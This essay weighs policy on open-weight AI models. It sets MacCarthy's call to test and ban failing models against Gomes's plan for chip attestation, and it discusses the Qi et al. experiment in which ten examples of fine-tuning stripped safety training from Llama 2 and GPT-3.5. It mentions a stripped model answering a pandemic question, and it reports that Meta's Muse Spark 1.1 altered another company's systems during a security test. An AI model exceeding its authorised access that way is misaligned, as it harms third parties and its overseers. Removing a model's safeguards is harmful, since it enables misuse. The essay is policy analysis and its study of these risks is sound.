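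Lawfare reports that in June, the day after Anthropic withdrew its models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, advertising access without borders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control can work only on something that exists in one place, and that it buys time at best. That time may be valuable if defenders use it, but this order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. A government worried about hacking would have done better to cut off the attackers and leave the people patching software alone, but a ban based on nationality cannot do that.

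A government can reach copies of a model indirectly, by ordering hosting sites to remove them and cloud companies not to run them. Such orders would go further than what sites already remove voluntarily, and they are the main idea behind proposals to restrict open weights.

### The case for restricting open weights

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to test open and closed models alike and ban the ones that fail. MacCarthy opposes banning open-weight models as a class, because they help small companies compete. But publishing the weights is a business decision, and MacCarthy doesn't see why it should excuse a company from testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy objects that this alone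 could exempt it from review. (Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta's models might not be powerful enough to qualify anyway.)

One objection to testing open-weight models is that attackers will use a version without the safeguards. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to exempt a model from testing. A better reply would be that the government should test the altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out what attackers could get from it.

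The other objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding people, which MacCarthy compares to an argument against gun control. Criminals still obtain many banned things, but bans make them harder to get. A banned model would disappear from Hugging Face and the large American clouds, so people would have to look for it on the dark web.

This argument is persuasive about casual offenders, who might not bother to get around a ban. It is weaker for anyone who downloaded the model before the ban, and for models that run on a single server, which can be anywhere. MacCarthy acknowledges that foreign companies and data centres are the main difficulty, and recommends negotiating with China. A ban would work best if the government imposed it before the weights were released, which requires testing the model before release and, for a Chinese model, China's help.

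Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes restrictions. It calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and for an end to export controls that don't achieve their aims. But it also says that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act, which is close to where MacCarthy would begin enforcement. Both sides could probably agree on rules for companies that rent out altered models, because these companies have addresses and customers, and keep control of the services they sell.

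### Gomes's reply

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can move the danger somewhere less visible. Most countries cannot train a leading model. Only 39 have public cloud regions, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Open-weight models let other countries adapt AI to their own languages and institutions without sending their data abroad. If rich countries cut off access to these models, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels or providers that Western regulators cannot oversee.

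Gomes compares three policies. Restriction alone leads users to move out of regulators' sight, though more of them stay visible if it is combined with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Gomes prefers the third policy, which keeps weights open and builds controls into the chips. A chip could produce a signed record (an attestation) of what it has been running, and it could block some work or slow down if its owner stopped reporting. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the records.

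The paper matches five threats to the measures best suited to them. Slightly simplified, the matches are:

| Threat | In the chips | In the software | Through institutions | Through liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Records of training, limits on chips without attestation | Tests before release and after changes | Required attack testing, release norms | Product liability for those who deploy altered models |
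| Extraction or distillation | Protected hardware for the weights | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registers of a model's origin, licences | Intellectual property claims |
| Hidden large-scale deployment | Attestation, prevention of cloning | Metering and monitoring | Audits and reporting | Liability for hosting platforms |
| Evading sanctions | Location checks | None | Enforcement of export controls | Penalties for suppliers and middlemen |
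| Large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks | Limits on chips without attestation | Output filters, limits on use | International standards, incident reports | Criminal and civil liability |

Gomes concludes that no single column is enough, which seems right. But several of the measures in the table work only if a cooperative company runs the model. An attacker with a private copy will not install output filters, file incident reports or meter their own use. That leaves only the chip measures and criminal law, and the chips needed for those measures barely exist. Gomes accepts that older chips without attestation would stay in use for years. The table omits hijacking because the paper is about open weights, so it can't be used to decide which threat should get the funding.

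### Does restriction miss the fine-tuning problem?

Gomes's most important objection to restriction is that it leaves "the more fundamental vulnerability untouched". The evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to the open-weight Llama 2 and also to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gomes reasons that if open and closed models share this weakness, keeping the weights private addresses only part of the problem.

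The experiment shows that closing the weights doesn't repair the weakness, but closing them does let the provider intervene. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning service, so it could have rejected the job, deleted the altered model or stopped selling fine-tuning. A provider's checks can fail, as Halawi and colleagues showed with GPT-4, but a provider that discovers a trick can respond to it. Meta had no way to respond to someone who did the same to Llama 2 at home. Customers of a closed model also can't edit out its refusals directly, because they never hold the weights.

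Restricting open-weight releases would address harmful fine-tuning of future models, as long as the weights stayed secret and the provider supervised its fine-tuning service. It wouldn't affect the models people already have, though this matters less the faster old models become obsolete. A ban would be nearly useless against crimes that today's open-weight models are good enough for, but could be quite useful against crimes that need a much better model.

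Gomes's alternative has the same gap that the paper finds in European law. Its first rule would require chips to record training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. The paper proposes setting that threshold well below the computing used to train leading models, but an attack that uses a millionth of the computing used to train the original model could easily fall below it too. Removing a model's refusals would leave no training run to record. The paper also calls for limits on chips without attestation, but limits strict enough to prevent such a small job would make the chips useless for most other purposes.

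The evidence for displacement is also indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling, the rapid growth of Hugging Face, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling was a response to hardware controls. Hugging Face grew while publishing weights was legal, and the employees were using public AI services against their employers' rules. These examples make displacement plausible, but they don't measure what happens when a government restricts the release of weights.

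Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that the benefit may disappear if legitimate users have no better alternative. MacCarthy could agree on this point, since someone who wants to hold back one exceptionally dangerous model can also support cheap, monitored access for the hospitals and universities that would have used it.
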